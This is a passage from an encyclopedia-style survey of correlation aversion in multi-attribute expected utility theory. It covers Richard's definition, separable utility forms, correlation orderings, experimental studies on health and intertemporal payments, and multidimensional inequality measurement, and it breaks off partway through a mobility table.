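# Multivariate risk aversion and correlation aversion across attributes

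## Richard's 1975 definition and the utility functions that satisfy it

Correlation aversion is an attitude to risk that applies only when outcomes have more than one attribute. An attribute is a dimension of the outcome that matters to the person choosing, such as wealth, health, or consumption in a given year. A correlation-averse person prefers a gamble that pairs good with bad across attributes to one that makes everything good or everything bad, when each attribute has the same odds in both gambles. Richard (1975) defined this attitude in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* and called it multivariate risk aversion. Economists have since used it to study health insurance, saving, inequality and catastrophes.

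### Expected utility and ordinary risk aversion

The idea belongs to expected utility theory, in which a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences among lotteries obey four axioms behaves as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest average utility. Roughly, the axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries, ranks them without cycles, does not reverse a preference because of a vanishingly small change in the odds, and keeps the same ranking when both lotteries are mixed with a third. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice, so an analyst can always set the utility of the worst outcome under consideration to 0 and that of the best to 1.

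With a single attribute, risk aversion means preferring the average of a gamble for sure to the gamble itself. Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, gives the example of a person who takes one unit for certain over an even chance of three units or none. The gamble averages one and a half units, so this person gives up half a unit on average to avoid the risk. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), who study what makes one gamble riskier than another, define a risk averter as a person with a concave utility function.

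With two attributes, a person can also care about how their levels are paired, which concavity in one attribute cannot describe. Suppose a coin toss decides both a person's wealth and their health. In the mixed lottery, heads brings good wealth and bad health, and tails brings bad wealth and good health. In the all-or-nothing lottery, heads brings good wealth and good health, and tails brings bad wealth and bad health. Either way, the person has a 50% chance of good wealth and a 50% chance of good health. The two lotteries therefore have the same marginal distributions, meaning the same probabilities for each attribute's levels when the other attribute is ignored, and differ only in how they pair wealth with health.

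Knowing how someone trades wealth against health under certainty does not reveal their attitude to multivariate risk either, because a value function ranks only sure outcomes. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, Whitmeyer (2026) compares an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with (½, ½) for certain. Someone who weights the two dimensions equally gets a total of ½ from each of these outcomes, so the weights alone do not distinguish the gamble from the sure outcome. But an investor may care which account pays off in which state, and a household may care whether trouble with wages and trouble with health arrive together. Only choices among multi-attribute lotteries reveal these preferences.

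### The definition and the cross-derivative test

Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, trace this concept to a 1952 paper by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and credit Richard with bringing it into economics. *On preferability* (2012) is the English translation of de Finetti's paper. Mark Rubinstein wrote in 2006 that de Finetti's 1952 work had also anticipated, by more than a decade, the measure of ordinary risk aversion usually credited to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Kadane and Bellone (2009), in *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, examined how far that is true and corrected some minor errors of de Finetti's.

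Richard's definition runs as follows. Let x be a worse and X a better level of the first attribute, and let y be a worse and Y a better level of the second. A person is multivariate risk averse if, for every such choice of levels, they prefer

an even chance of (X, y) or (x, Y)

to

an even chance of (X, Y) or (x, y).

Beccacece (2024), in *Multivariate risk attitude*, quotes Richard's description of someone who would rather have "some of the 'best' and some of the 'worst'" than gamble on the two extremes. Aumann reads this as a taste for hedging, since a loss in one attribute always comes with a win in the other. Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, renamed the attitude correlation aversion, and the name has stuck. A person who is always indifferent between the two lotteries is correlation neutral, and one who always prefers the all-or-nothing lottery is correlation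 seeking. Eeckhoudt and colleagues point out that a sensible person may hedge at some levels of wealth and health and gamble at others, and so fit none of these labels.

Under expected utility the preference turns into an inequality. The mixed lottery is at least as good when

½u(X, y) + ½u(x, Y) ≥ ½u(X, Y) + ½u(x, y).

Doubling both sides and moving terms across gives

u(X, Y) − u(x, Y) ≤ u(X, y) − u(x, y).

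The left side is the gain from better wealth when health is good, and the right side is the gain from the same improvement when health is bad. So a correlation-averse person gains less from an improvement in one attribute the better off they already are in the other. This holds for either attribute, because the same inequality can be rearranged to compare gains in health.

When u is smooth, let u₁₂ be its cross derivative, the rate at which the marginal utility of the first attribute changes as the second rises. The left side of the last inequality minus the right side equals the double integral of u₁₂ over the rectangle whose corners are the four outcomes. If u₁₂ is zero or negative everywhere, that integral cannot be positive, so the inequality holds for every rectangle. If u₁₂ were positive at some point, then by continuity it would be positive on a small rectangle around that point, and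 on that rectangle the person would prefer the all-or-nothing lottery. Correlation aversion is therefore equivalent to u₁₂ ≤ 0 everywhere, a result Epstein and Tanny credit to Richard. With more than two attributes, the condition applies to each pair.

Eeckhoudt and colleagues have good reasons for not saying whether u₁₂ ≤ 0 should be expected for wealth and health. Money may be worth less to people who are too ill to enjoy it, in which case wealth and health are complements, u₁₂ is positive, and the person seeks correlation. But money may also be worth more to the ill, who can spend it on making life bearable, in which case the two are substitutes and u₁₂ is negative. Neither pattern is irrational, and the definition describes a preference without recommending it.

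The required sign of u₁₂ also depends on whether more of an attribute is better or worse. If more is worse, as with pain or pollution, a mixed lottery pairs high wealth with high pain and low wealth with low pain. Preferring that lottery requires u₁₂ ≥ 0, the reverse of the usual condition. Peter and Rey (2022), in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking*, extend the definition to undesirable attributes so that the theory stays consistent. An analyst can get the same effect by measuring freedom from pain instead of pain.

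Richard proved his results for sufficiently regular utility functions. Engelbrecht (1977), in *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions*, showed that they carry over to "quite arbitrary utility functions". The extension matters for attributes such as being alive or dead. Utility can't be differentiated with respect to an attribute that has only two levels, but the two lotteries can still be compared.

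### Utility independence and the three separable forms

Several attributes can be combined in too many ways to ask a person about the utility of each combination. Decision analysts in the 1960s and 1970s therefore looked for simple conditions on preferences that would break a utility function into one-attribute pieces. The most useful of these was utility independence. Wealth is utility independent of health if the person ranks gambles over wealth in the same way at every level of health. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, arrived at this condition by requiring that Pratt's measure of risk aversion for one attribute not vary with the levels of the others. Pratt's measure is minus the second derivative of utility divided by the first derivative. The definition in terms of rankings needs no derivatives and covers more cases.

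The condition is about gambles on one attribute at a time, and it implies nothing directly about pairing. Even so, when it holds in both directions it pins down almost the whole function. Keeney's argument is short. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a constant and a positive multiple, so if wealth is utility independent of health, utility at health level y must be a rescaled copy of utility at some reference level y₀:

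u(x, y) = f(y) u(x, y₀) + g(y), with f(y) positive.

If health is also utility independent of wealth, then for a reference level x₀ of wealth

u(x, y) = h(x) u(x₀, y) + m(x).

Set u(x₀, y₀) = 0. Putting x = x₀ into the first equation shows that g(y) is just u(x₀, y), and putting y = y₀ into the second shows that m(x) is u(x, y₀). Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives

[f(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [h(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

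The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant. Call it K. Substituting back yields

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + K u(x, y₀) u(x₀, y).

It is convenient to write u(x, y₀) as k₁u₁(x) and u(x₀, y) as k₂u₂(y), where u₁ and u₂ are utility functions for one attribute each, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Then

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂ u₁u₂.

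Three cases follow, according to the sign of K. If K is zero, the last term disappears and utility is additive, a plain sum of one function per attribute. If K is not zero, multiplying the equation by K and adding 1 turns it into a product:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂).

When K is positive, utility is (apart from scale) the product of two factors that rise as outcomes improve. When K is negative, both factors shrink as outcomes improve, and utility is minus their product. Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, calls these the positive and negative multiplicative forms, and credits R. F. Meyer with deriving both of them and the additive form for planning over many periods in the early 1970s. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gave conditions for the additive or multiplicative form with any number of attributes. The number of assumptions equals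 the number of attributes, and each concerns trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, so a decision maker can realistically check them. The paper also sketches an application with six attributes, the development of Mexico City's airport facilities.

Richard joined this work to the new kind of risk aversion. Having given behavioural assumptions that are necessary and sufficient for a utility function to take one of three separable forms, Richard showed that only the negative multiplicative form has multivariate risk aversion. For two attributes the cross-derivative test makes this almost immediate. Differentiating Keeney's form once in each attribute gives

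u₁₂ = K k₁k₂ u₁′ u₂′,

and since everything on the right except K is positive, u₁₂ has the sign of K. A positive multiplicative function is correlation seeking, an additive one neutral, a negative multiplicative one correlation averse.

An additive function has a cross derivative of zero, so it satisfies the weak condition, u₁₂ ≤ 0, as a borderline case. Richard's finding concerns the strict version, in which the person strictly prefers the mixed lottery. Harvey also states the finding for the strict version, writing that strict multivariate risk aversion and mutual utility independence together imply the negative multiplicative form.

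The additive form is probably the most important case, because economists use it by habit, most often as a discounted sum of utilities over the years of a life. Anyone who uses it assumes, perhaps without noticing, that it does not matter whether misfortunes come together. Epstein and Tanny note that a utility function is correlation neutral if and only if it is additive, with or without utility independence. Neutrality implies additivity because, if the person is indifferent for every choice of levels, fixing x and y gives u(X, Y) = u(X, y) + u(x, Y) − u(x, y), which is a function of X plus a function of Y.

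Utility independence is restrictive because, without it, a person's attitude toward correlation can vary with the levels of the attributes. Eeckhoudt and colleagues offer the function u = xy − ½x²y², with both attributes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is increasing and concave in each attribute, but its cross derivative is 1 − 2xy. A person with this utility seeks correlation when the product of wealth and health is below one half and avoids it when the product is above one half. Under mutual utility independence, a single constant K governs every pair of levels, so a person's preference between one pair of lotteries is enough to determine their attitude toward correlation at all levels.

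### A worked example

Take wealth and health again, with one good and one bad level of each. Both bad has utility 0 and both good has utility 1. Then k₁ is the utility of good wealth with bad health, and k₂ that of good health with bad wealth. To find k₁, an interviewer asks what chance of having both, with neither as the alternative, the person would just accept in exchange for good wealth and bad health for certain. If the answer is 70%, k₁ is 0.7. Because the utility of both good must come to 1, k₁ + k₂ + K k₁k₂ = 1, and so

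K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂).

Here are three people for whom k₁ and k₂ happen to be equal:

| k₁ = k₂ | K | Utility of the mixed lottery | Utility of the all-or-nothing lottery | Chance of (good, good) that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.82 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% |

The person with 0.7 is correlation averse. The first good thing brings 0.7 of the utility of having both and the second adds only 0.3, so someone with one good thing would lose more utility by dropping to neither than they would gain by getting both. This person rejects an even chance of both or neither, and needs at least a 70% chance of both to give up the mixed lottery. That break-even chance is a useful measure of the strength of the aversion because odds are easier to think about than an abstract constant. The person with 0.5 has an additive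 utility function and does not care how the outcomes are paired. For the person with 0.3, wealth or health alone brings only 0.3 of the utility of having both, the second good thing adds 0.7, and the all-or-nothing lottery is preferable as long as the chance of getting both is above 30%.

The constants k₁ and k₂ need not be equal. If k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 0.4, K is about −0.63 and the mixed lottery has an expected utility of 0.6. Its expected utility is always the average of k₁ and k₂, so a person prefers it to the even all-or-nothing lottery exactly when k₁ + k₂ > 1.

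### Risk aversion in each attribute is not enough

The comparison in the example would come out the same whether each of u₁ and u₂ were concave, linear or convex between its end points. This suggests that a person can dislike risk in both wealth and health and still have any attitude towards how the two are paired.

A person with the utility function u = x^0.4 y^0.4 over wealth x and health y is risk averse in each attribute, but prefers a lottery that makes both good or both bad to one that makes one good and the other bad. Suppose the bad level of each attribute is 1 and the good level is 32, which gives 32^0.4 = 4. With health at 1, an even chance of wealth 1 or 32 has an expected utility of 2.5, while the average wealth of 16.5 for certain has a utility of about 3.07. The same holds for health by symmetry. The person also turns down fair bets on both attributes together, since 16.5 of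 each for certain has a utility of about 9.42, while an even chance of (1, 1) or (32, 32) has an expected utility of 8.5. An even chance of (1, 32) or (32, 1), however, has an expected utility of 4, so the person much prefers the lottery over (1, 1) and (32, 32). The cross derivative of u, 0.16 x^−0.6 y^−0.6, is positive everywhere.

Changing the signs gives u = −x^−0.4 y^−0.4. The mixed lottery now has utility −0.25 and the all-or-nothing lottery about −0.53, so the preference reverses. Eeckhoudt and colleagues use the general families containing these two functions as their standard pair of opposite cases. The function log x + log y falls between them because it is additive and therefore neutral. All three functions are concave and rank sure outcomes by the product of x and y. Three people with these utilities would therefore agree on every choice without risk and refuse every fair bet,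 so such choices could not tell them apart. Their k₁ and k₂ do differ. When utility is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both constants are 0.2 for the original function, 0.8 for the one with changed signs and 0.5 for the logarithmic one.

Beccacece uses an example about treating a plant disease to show that a decision maker with a concave utility can be correlation seeking, and that a correlation averse one can have a utility that is not concave. Let p be the share of plants that end up healthy and q the share that end up sick, with the rest dead. The first treatment leaves half the plants dead for certain and the other half either all healthy or all sick, with equal probability. The second leaves either no plants dead (half healthy, half sick) or every plant dead, also with equal probability. A decision maker with the concave utility −(p − 3)² − 2(q − 3)² + (p − 3)(q − 3) prefers the second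 treatment, which has an expected utility of −15.25 against −15.375 for the first. A decision maker whose utility has −6(p − 3)(q − 3) as its last term instead prefers the first treatment, by −67.875 to −68.625. This second decision maker is risk averse in p alone, risk averse in q alone and correlation averse, but their utility is not concave in the two together. They would even choose the first treatment over a sure result of a quarter healthy and a quarter sick, which is that treatment's average outcome and has a utility of about −68.06.

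## From 1977: ranking degrees of correlation, the link with ordinary risk aversion, and tests on people

Richard's definition compares two extreme lotteries, one in which wealth and health always move in opposite directions and one in which they always move together. Most real choices lie between these extremes. For example, a sick-pay scheme funded by healthy workers makes illness and poverty coincide less often but doesn't separate them completely. Epstein and Tanny wanted to know when one joint distribution is more correlated than another in a sense that every correlation-averse person would accept, whatever their utility function.

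### Ranking degrees of correlation

Their building block is the correlation-increasing transformation. Pick two levels of each attribute, take some probability away from the two outcomes that pair high with low, and give it to the outcomes that pair high with high and low with low. Here is a shift of ten percentage points:

| | Bad health | Good health |
|---|---|---|
| Bad wealth | 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.15 |
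| Good wealth | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.35 |

Every row and column still adds up to 0.5, so the marginal distributions stay the same. Wealth and health were independent at first, but now a person with good wealth has a 70% chance of good health.

Moving an amount ε of probability in this way changes expected utility by

ε [u(X, Y) + u(x, y) − u(X, y) − u(x, Y)],

and the bracket is never positive for a correlation-averse person. Someone for whom one good thing alone is worth 0.7 of having both sees expected utility fall from 0.60 to 0.56 in the table. Someone for whom it is worth only 0.3 sees a rise from 0.40 to 0.44.

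When attributes have many levels, one distribution may differ from another by a long series of such shifts, and it would be tedious to look for the series. Epstein and Tanny found a simpler test. Take two distributions F and G with the same marginals, and choose a threshold for each attribute. If the chance that both attributes fall at or below their thresholds is at least as high under G as under F, for every choice of thresholds, then G is at least as correlated as F. For distributions with finitely many outcomes, they proved that G passes this test exactly when a finite series of correlation-increasing transformations leads from F to G. (It makes no difference that the test looks at low outcomes. With fixed marginals, any rise in the chance of "both low" brings an equal rise in the chance of "both high".)

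Their main theorem is that G passes the test if and only if no correlation-averse person prefers G to F. One direction is easy, since no step in the series can raise such a person's expected utility. For the other direction, suppose the test fails at some pair of thresholds, so that F gives the higher chance of falling short on both. A person whose utility is 1 if at least one attribute clears its threshold and 0 otherwise is correlation averse and prefers G. The full proof replaces such step functions with continuous utilities that approximate them arbitrarily closely. Rothschild and Stiglitz had used the same strategy for a single attribute, with mean-preserving spreads instead of correlation-increasing transformations and risk-averse people instead of correlation-averse ones.

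The ranking is only partial, and this is where covariance, the most familiar measure of dependence, can mislead. Suppose wealth can be 1, 2 or 4 and health 1 or 2. In the first distribution all six combinations have probability 1/6. The second is as follows:

| | Wealth 1 | Wealth 2 | Wealth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health 1 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Health 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The marginals are the same as before, and the covariance has risen from 0 to 1/12. Yet a correlation-averse person with the utility −1/(xy) prefers the second distribution, which has an expected utility of −0.427, compared with −0.4375 for the first. The second distribution ties high wealth to good health, which this person dislikes a little, but it also makes the poorest less likely to be ill, which matters more to them. The threshold test can't rank the two distributions, because the chance of having both wealth 1 and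 health 1 has fallen from 1/6 to 1/12, while the chance of having health 1 and wealth of at most 2 has risen from 1/3 to 5/12.

More correlation in Epstein and Tanny's sense does always mean at least as much covariance. The converse fails, and they show that covariance is a safe guide to a person's preferences only if utility has the form

u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + αxy.

With fixed marginals, the first two terms have the same expected value in every distribution, so only the expected value of xy matters. It changes one for one with covariance. The other safe case restricts the risks instead of the utility. If both distributions are bivariate normal with the same marginals, the one with the larger covariance passes the threshold test.

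Covariance also depends on how the attributes are measured. If an analyst records the logarithm of wealth in the example above, the covariance is zero in both distributions. Epstein and Tanny argue, I think rightly in substance, that whether two attributes go together should not depend on that choice.

### Ordinary risk aversion on another scale

When two attributes are perfect substitutes, such as the balances of two bank accounts, correlation aversion is the same as ordinary risk aversion about their total. The owner cares only about the total, and positive correlation makes it riskier. More generally, Epstein and Tanny note that if a correlation-averse person's utility rises in both attributes, anyone who ranks sure outcomes the same way but is more risk averse is also correlation averse.

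Aumann proved that this tendency becomes an equivalence when a person's preferences among sure outcomes are separable, meaning that a sum v(x, y) = v₁(x) + v₂(y) represents them. Gérard Debreu gave conditions in the 1950s under which an additive value function exists. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, and it does not depend on choices under risk. The person's utility u must rank sure outcomes in the same way as v, so u = h(v) for some increasing function h. The person is then correlation averse in Richard's strict sense exactly when h is strictly concave.

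This follows from comparing the two lotteries on the value scale. Suppose the worst outcome has value s, the improvement in wealth adds a, and the improvement in health adds b. The mixed lottery then gives s + a or s + b, and the all-or-nothing lottery gives s or s + a + b. Both average s + (a + b)/2, but the second is more spread out, and a person dislikes every such spread exactly when h is concave. On Aumann's account, multivariate risk aversion is ordinary risk aversion, measured on a scale that comes from the person's own trade-offs instead of from money. Richard had presented it as a new type, peculiar to utility functions of several attributes.

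Aumann shows that the attitude doesn't depend on how the attributes are grouped if sure preferences are separable under both groupings, because both yield the same value function and therefore the same h. In that case, someone can't like to hedge between today and tomorrow but not between work and pleasure. Separability is restrictive, though, since, as Aumann admits, a person who had Chinese food today may want something else tomorrow.

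A small case shows how much risk attitudes can differ behind identical sure preferences. Let x and y each be 1 or 2, and take three people with the utilities log x + log y, xy and −1/(xy):

| Utility | (1, 1) | (1, 2) or (2, 1) | (2, 2) | Mixed lottery | All-or-nothing lottery | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x + log y | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | neutral |
| xy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | seeking |
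| −1/(xy) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.625 | averse |

All three rank sure outcomes by the product xy, and v = log x + log y is a value function for each. The second utility is e^v, which is convex in v, and the third is −e^(−v), which is concave. An analyst can't distinguish these people by their choices under certainty, and assuming additive utility rules out any difference in how they rank lotteries, because two people with additive utilities who agree about sure outcomes must also agree about every lottery.

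This way of measuring also changes what counts as risk aversion for money. Aumann describes a comfortable retiree who turns down an even chance of tripling their savings or losing everything. Economists would usually call the refusal risk averse. But on the retiree's own value scale, losing everything may be far worse than tripling the savings would be good. If so, a risk-neutral person with the same value scale would refuse too.

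Aumann also describes the same attitude less obviously, using repeated gambles. Suppose each day brings an independent, even chance of 0 or 1 on the value scale, and a person's utility is −e^(−total value). They regard about 0.38 for certain as equally good, although the gamble averages 0.5. If they take the sure 0.38 every day, then with probability 1 their total eventually falls below what the gambles would have given them and stays below, which is worse by their own ranking of sure outcomes. That doesn't prove the policy foolish, since on any given date the gambles might still have gone badly.

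Correlation can even make a risk-averse person want to keep a risk. Suppose wealth is 2 when health is 1 and 1 when health is 2, with equal odds, and utility is −1/(x²y²) for wealth x and health y. At any fixed level of health, this person would prefer the average of a wealth gamble to the gamble. But replacing this gamble with a sure wealth of 1.5 lowers expected utility from −0.25 to about −0.28, because the gamble pays more when health is bad. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, identify which utility functions rule out such reversals under various kinds of dependence, including when utility varies with the state of the world.

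### Combining good with bad

Eeckhoudt and colleagues placed correlation aversion in a wider family of preferences for "combining good with bad". In each case, a person faces two harms and prefers a 50-50 chance of one or the other to a 50-50 chance of both or neither. If the harms are a fixed loss of wealth and a fixed loss of health, this preference is correlation aversion. If they are a fixed loss of health and a zero-mean wealth risk, it is cross-prudence in health, which means the person would rather bear the financial risk when healthy. Cross-prudence in wealth means the person would rather bear a zero-mean health risk when richer. If the harms are two independent zero-mean risks, one to wealth and one to health, the preference is cross-temperance. Under expected utility, the last three preferences correspond to u₁₁₂ ≥ 0, u₁₂₂ ≥ 0 and u₁₁₂₂ ≤ 0 respectively. The utility −1/(xy) has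 all of these signs, but xy − ½x²y² is cross-temperate without being cross-prudent, so the preferences need not occur together. Eeckhoudt and colleagues do not treat any of them as a requirement of rationality.

Their lotteries are also convenient for experiments. A subject only has to choose between two 50-50 gambles, and the choice reveals the preference whether or not the subject maximizes expected utility.

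### Health and wealth

Most of the field evidence is indirect. Researchers estimate whether an extra dollar is worth more or less to people in poor health, and infer an attitude to correlation from the sign of the cross derivative. W. Kip Viscusi and William Evans analysed data on workplace injuries in 1990 and found a positive cross derivative, which implies correlation seeking. In 1991 they looked only at minor injuries and found that the cross derivative was almost always negative. Eeckhoudt and colleagues cite the two studies as a warning against assuming the same sign everywhere. A plausible explanation is that a serious injury stops people from enjoying many of the things money can buy, while a minor one mostly creates expenses.

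Later studies disagree on whether money is worth more in good health or in poor health. Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, list six that find it is worth more in good health and four that find it is worth less. Theorists often favour the first view. Peter and Rey note that models often describe a person who dislikes risk in wealth and in health separately, yet seeks correlation between them.

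Attema and colleagues offered the lotteries directly to 98 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The subjects imagined having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. In one question, they chose between an even chance of gaining either €20,000 or 9 years and an even chance of gaining both or neither. About 74% chose the first, correlation-averse option. When the question was about losing €30,000 or 1 year, only 30% made the correlation-averse choice. Subjects made an average of 2.31 correlation-averse choices in three questions about gains and 0.97 in three about losses. Choosing at random would give an average of 1.5.

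Expected utility over final wealth and lifespan could account for this reversal only if the cross derivative happened to change sign around the endowment the experimenters had picked. More likely, subjects judged the outcomes as gains and losses from that endowment. If so, the same person may look correlation averse or correlation seeking depending on how a doctor or an insurer words the question. The outcomes were hypothetical and the subjects received course credits, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain.

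The evidence for the more elaborate preferences was weaker. For gains, subjects made an average of 1.81 of 3 choices in line with cross-prudence in wealth, a modest but statistically significant difference from chance. Their choices on cross-prudence in health (here, length of life) and on cross-temperance did not differ significantly from chance. For losses, none of the averages for cross-prudence did either.

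The choice of health attribute seems to matter too. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2022), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality-adjusted life year model*, paired length of life with quality of life and found a preference for positive correlation. This makes sense if extra years are worth more when they are good years. The quality-adjusted life year, a standard health measure, multiplies years by quality, so a person who maximised its expected value would be correlation seeking.

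An early experiment with consumer goods gave a much clearer result. In 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt asked 18 subjects about lotteries over gallons of gasoline and pounds of ground beef. All but two were clearly averse to gambles that gave them both goods or neither. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) describe the experiment in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* and add that this aversion appeared unrelated to the subjects' risk aversion for a single good. In the Rotterdam experiment the two kinds of aversion did go together, as one would expect from Aumann's theorem, and the larger sample makes that finding more credible.

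### Payments over time

When the attributes are payments at different dates, experimenters can use real money. Andersen and colleagues did so in 2009 with 413 Danes selected to represent the adult population. Each subject made 40 choices between two gambles. One gamble paid a large sum at one date and a small sum at the other, with chance deciding the order. The other paid either two large sums or two small ones. The dates were between two weeks and a year apart. Separate tasks measured the same people's risk aversion for money paid at a single date and their impatience, because either could affect how they valued payments over time.

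The estimates point clearly to correlation aversion. Subjects had an ordinary risk-aversion coefficient of 0.35 and a separate coefficient of 0.32 for risk to the discounted total of utility over time. The second coefficient would be zero if utility were additive. An even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both pays 3,950 kroner in total on average. The estimated premium for avoiding this risk is 1,522 kroner, including 612 kroner due to correlation aversion, which the usual discounted sum of utilities would miss. But these figures depend on particular formulas for utility, and most of the estimates assume expected utility.

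Other experimenters have avoided such formulas. Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, paired a subject's wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with another person's wealth in a second experiment. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, report that Ebert and van de Kuilen found in a 2019 paper that subjects made the correlation-averse choice in 1.92 of 3 cases on average.

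Rohde and Yu asked 256 students how much money today would be as good as a lottery paying €5 or €10 at each of two dates. In one version the two payments were always equal, in another they were always different, and in a third they were independent. The students were never asked to compare two kinds of correlation, since the comparison might exaggerate the effect. They valued the always-different version most and the always-equal version least. The average gap between these two was 6% to 8% of the value of the independent version, depending on the dates.

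Subjects varied a lot around that average. When Rohde and Yu classified them by their answers across the three pairs of dates, more than a third were neutral and between 12% and 17% were correlation seeking. Some of the neutrality may come from the method, because subjects revealed their valuations in steps of €1, and a gap of 6% or 8% on amounts below €15 is about one step.

More seriously, most subjects violated expected utility. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the always-equal and always-different versions produces the independent one. Under expected utility, its value must therefore lie between theirs, so anyone who prefers independence to positive correlation must also prefer negative correlation to independence. For each pair of dates, only 32% to 42% of subjects had the same attitude in both comparisons. Nearly a fifth were correlation averse in one and correlation seeking in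 the other.

Suppose a person adds up discounted utilities in the standard way but gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of less than one half. Rohde and Yu show that this person will prefer negative to positive correlation even though their utility function is additive. So an experiment can show that people avoid positively correlated payments without showing that the cross derivative of their utility is negative.

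Correlation over time also brings information, which some people may value for its own sake. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares one coin toss that settles consumption in every future period with a fresh toss each period. Fresh tosses let good and bad periods offset each other, but with a single toss people learn at once what they will consume in every period. Stanca calls a person correlation averse only if they value the offsetting more than the early information. Rohde and Yu told half of their subjects their results at the end of the session, while the other half found out as the payments arrived. The measured degrees of correlation aversion did not differ between the groups, but the stakes were only a few euros, so subjects had little to gain from knowing early.

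## From 1982: correlated disadvantages in the measurement of welfare and inequality

The distribution of income and health across a population has the same mathematical form as a lottery. If 30% of people are both poor and ill, 0.3 is a share instead of a probability, but the calculations are the same. Anthony Atkinson used this parallel in 1970 to study inequality of income alone. Palmisano and Petrillo (2021), in *A general rank-dependent approach for distributional comparisons*, credit Serge-Christophe Kolm with noting in 1977 that the parallel extends to several dimensions.

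In this setting, u(x, y) is the amount that a person with income x and health y adds to social welfare, as judged by whoever is comparing societies. It no longer describes anyone's taste for risk. Correlation aversion becomes the judgement that a society is worse when the same people are poor, ill and badly schooled than when these disadvantages are spread across different people. Someone can hold that view and still be happy to take risks with their own wealth and health.

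### Two societies with the same averages

Take two societies of two people each, with income and health measured on scales where more is better:

| | Person 1 (income, health) | Person 2 (income, health) |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified society | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Mixed society | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |

In both societies, average income and average health are 2.5. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, is 0.3 for both income and health. An index built from those averages or Ginis therefore gives both societies the same score. Foster and Lokshin (2024), in *Multidimensional and Specific Inequalities*, make this criticism of "dashboards", which list the inequality in each dimension separately, and of weighted averages of such figures.

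The Human Development Index has the same limitation within countries. It combines each country's average income, life expectancy and schooling, so it can't show who is both poor and ill. When Muller and Trannoy (2003) discussed it in *A Dominance Approach to Well-being Inequality across Countries*, the index was a simple arithmetic mean of the three, after rescaling. The United Nations switched to a geometric mean in 2010, but the limitation remains because the index still uses national averages.

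Adding up u over people can distinguish the two societies, and the sign of u₁₂ decides which one comes out ahead:

| u(x, y) | Sign of u₁₂ | Stratified society | Mixed society |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x + y) | negative | 4.24 | 4.47 |
| √x + √y | zero | 6 | 6 |
| √(xy) | positive | 5 | 4 |

### Atkinson and Bourguignon's test

Few people would agree on an exact formula for u, but they might agree on some of its properties. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982), in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status*, looked for comparisons that come out the same way for every u with given properties. Social welfare is the average of u over the population,

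W = ∫∫ u(x, y) f(x, y) dx dy,

where f is the joint density of income and health. According to Muller (2019), in *Social Shock Sharing and Stochastic Dominance*, their widest class contains every function with u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁₂ ≤ 0, a condition on the cross derivative that Levy and Paroush had already proposed in 1974.

Let F(x, y) be the share of people with income of at most x and health of at most y, and let F₁(x) and F₂(y) be the shares for income alone and health alone. Write Δ for the first society's figure minus the second's, and a and b for the highest levels of income and health. Integrating by parts gives

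ΔW = −∫ u₁(x, b) ΔF₁(x) dx − ∫ u₂(a, y) ΔF₂(y) dy + ∫∫ u₁₂(x, y) ΔF(x, y) dx dy.

If ΔF is never positive, neither are ΔF₁ and ΔF₂, since each is ΔF with the other threshold at its maximum. All three terms are then zero or positive. So the first society has at least as much welfare if its share of people below both an income line and a health line is no larger than the second's, wherever the lines are drawn. The condition is also necessary, for the reason Epstein and Tanny gave about lotteries. When the marginal distributions are equal, the test is the same as Epstein and Tanny's ranking of correlation, but it can also compare societies that differ in average income or health.

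Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, describe how Atkinson and Bourguignon applied the idea to mobility between generations. The attributes are now a parent's income and their child's, and the data are tables showing where the children of each income class end up. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the percentage for country A and the second is for country B:

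| Parents' income | Child in bottom third | Child in middle third | Child in top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 40 / 60 | 35 / 30 | 25 / 10 |
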